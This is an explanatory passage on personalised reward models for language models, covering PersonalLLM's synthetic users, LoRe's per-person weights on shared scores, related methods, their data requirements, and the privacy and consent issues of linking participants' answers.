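An ordinary reward model gives each response one score for everybody. A personalised one can calculate several scores and weight them differently for each person. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, used this idea to create artificial users for testing. They took ten existing reward models and gave each artificial user a random set of weights:

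score for user i = w₁ × (score from model 1) + … + w₁₀ × (score from model 10).

The users then chose among eight good responses to each of 1,000 test prompts. A majority agreed on one response for only about half of the prompts. When Zollo and colleagues instead prompted a single reward model with 500 personas, a majority agreed on nearly 90%. The weighted users were about twice as diverse as the personas by several measures, but they did not represent real people, and Zollo and colleagues did not claim otherwise.

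Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, learn the scores themselves from human choices. Their model calculates a list of scores R for each response, and each person has a list of weights w that are never negative and add up to 1. The probability that the person prefers response A to response B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (R_A − R_B))),

where the dot means multiplying each weight by its score difference and adding the results.

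To apply the same formula to toothpaste, suppose mint scores 3 for freshness and 1 for gentleness, while cinnamon scores 1 and 2. Ana's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so mint totals 2.6 and cinnamon 1.2, and the probability that she prefers mint is 80%. Chloe has the opposite weights, so her totals are 1.4 and 1.8 and her probability of preferring mint is 40%. Personal weights can therefore change the predicted order of the products, which an offset cannot do. In practice the dimensions have no labels such as "freshness", because training finds whichever dimensions best explain people's choices.

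Training estimates the scores and the weights together from many people's comparisons. For a new person, Bose and colleagues keep the scores fixed and estimate only the weights, which takes a few comparisons. This works as long as the shared scores cover what the person cares about. If none of them reflects sweetness, the model can't learn that Dev chooses toothpaste by sweetness, however many comparisons Dev makes.

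Related methods try to reduce the number of comparisons or the computation needed for each new person. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes a system that asks the person to compare the pairs of responses it is least certain about. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) presents a method that learns a good starting point for the weights, so that one or a few small adjustments are enough. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) estimates the weights in a single step, with no further training.

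That last method was tested on both real PRISM participants and the artificial users from PersonalLLM. The artificial users favour any method of this family because their preferences are constructed as weighted sums of scores. Real preferences may not have that form, and PRISM-X suggests that the part of the gain that comes from personalization can be small when real people judge the outcome.

### What the methods require from people

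All these methods ask less of a participant than a two-hour interview does, but they differ in what happens when a new person or a new topic comes along:

| Method | Answers from each person | New person | New topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken offset | About 5 ratings | Starts from the average | Only general generosity carries over |
| Examples in the prompt | 5 or 6 in the studies above | Works once the person has given examples | Needs related examples |
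| Ridge regression | A full record, but no answer to the target question | Works if the person has the same record | Needs other people's answers |
| Training with ID numbers | About 40 or more | No gain | Tested only on new texts within the same task |
| Personal add-on (Aplaud) | 20 to 40 | Needs a short training run | Tested on questions from the same survey |
| Personal code (PRISM-X) | About 46 ratings | Uses a general code | Gains extended to one new topic |
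| Personal weights on shared scores | A few comparisons | Needs new weights only | Works if the shared scores cover it |

Every method also has to link each person's answers to one another, and most must keep that link for later use, so a fully anonymous survey is not enough. People can still be identified after their names are removed. Orlikowski and colleagues' model used a combination of four demographic traits to identify people. Those traits identify fewer people in a homogeneous sample, but a person's answers can also identify them, since 20 yes-or-no questions have more than a million possible answer patterns.

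Participants in PRISM-X agreed both to the new experiment and to having their new data linked to their old data. Organisations that want a model to answer follow-up questions on behalf of past respondents should ask them for similar permission, because people who agreed to a survey may not have agreed to let a model answer for them.

PRISM-X participants found it more acceptable for a system to learn from preferences they state or ratings they give (an average of 74 on a scale from 0 to 100) than to infer their preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits (53). The participants had all returned to a study of personalisation, so the wider public may be more wary.

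Simulating a person is a poor way to find out whether they would agree to share their data. In *PrivacySim*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) asked nine models to predict the data-sharing decisions of 1,000 real people from their demographics, experience with AI and attitudes to privacy. The best model matched 40.4% of the decisions, most of which were on four- or five-point scales. Stated attitudes were often not the best predictor, because people who worry about privacy may still share their data when they want a useful answer.

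Withdrawing consent is simpler with some methods than with others. A firm can delete Ana's offset, her examples or her personal weights from a file. But if it has also trained a shared model on her answers, deleting the file doesn't remove what the model learned from them. The surest way to remove that is to retrain the model without her answers.
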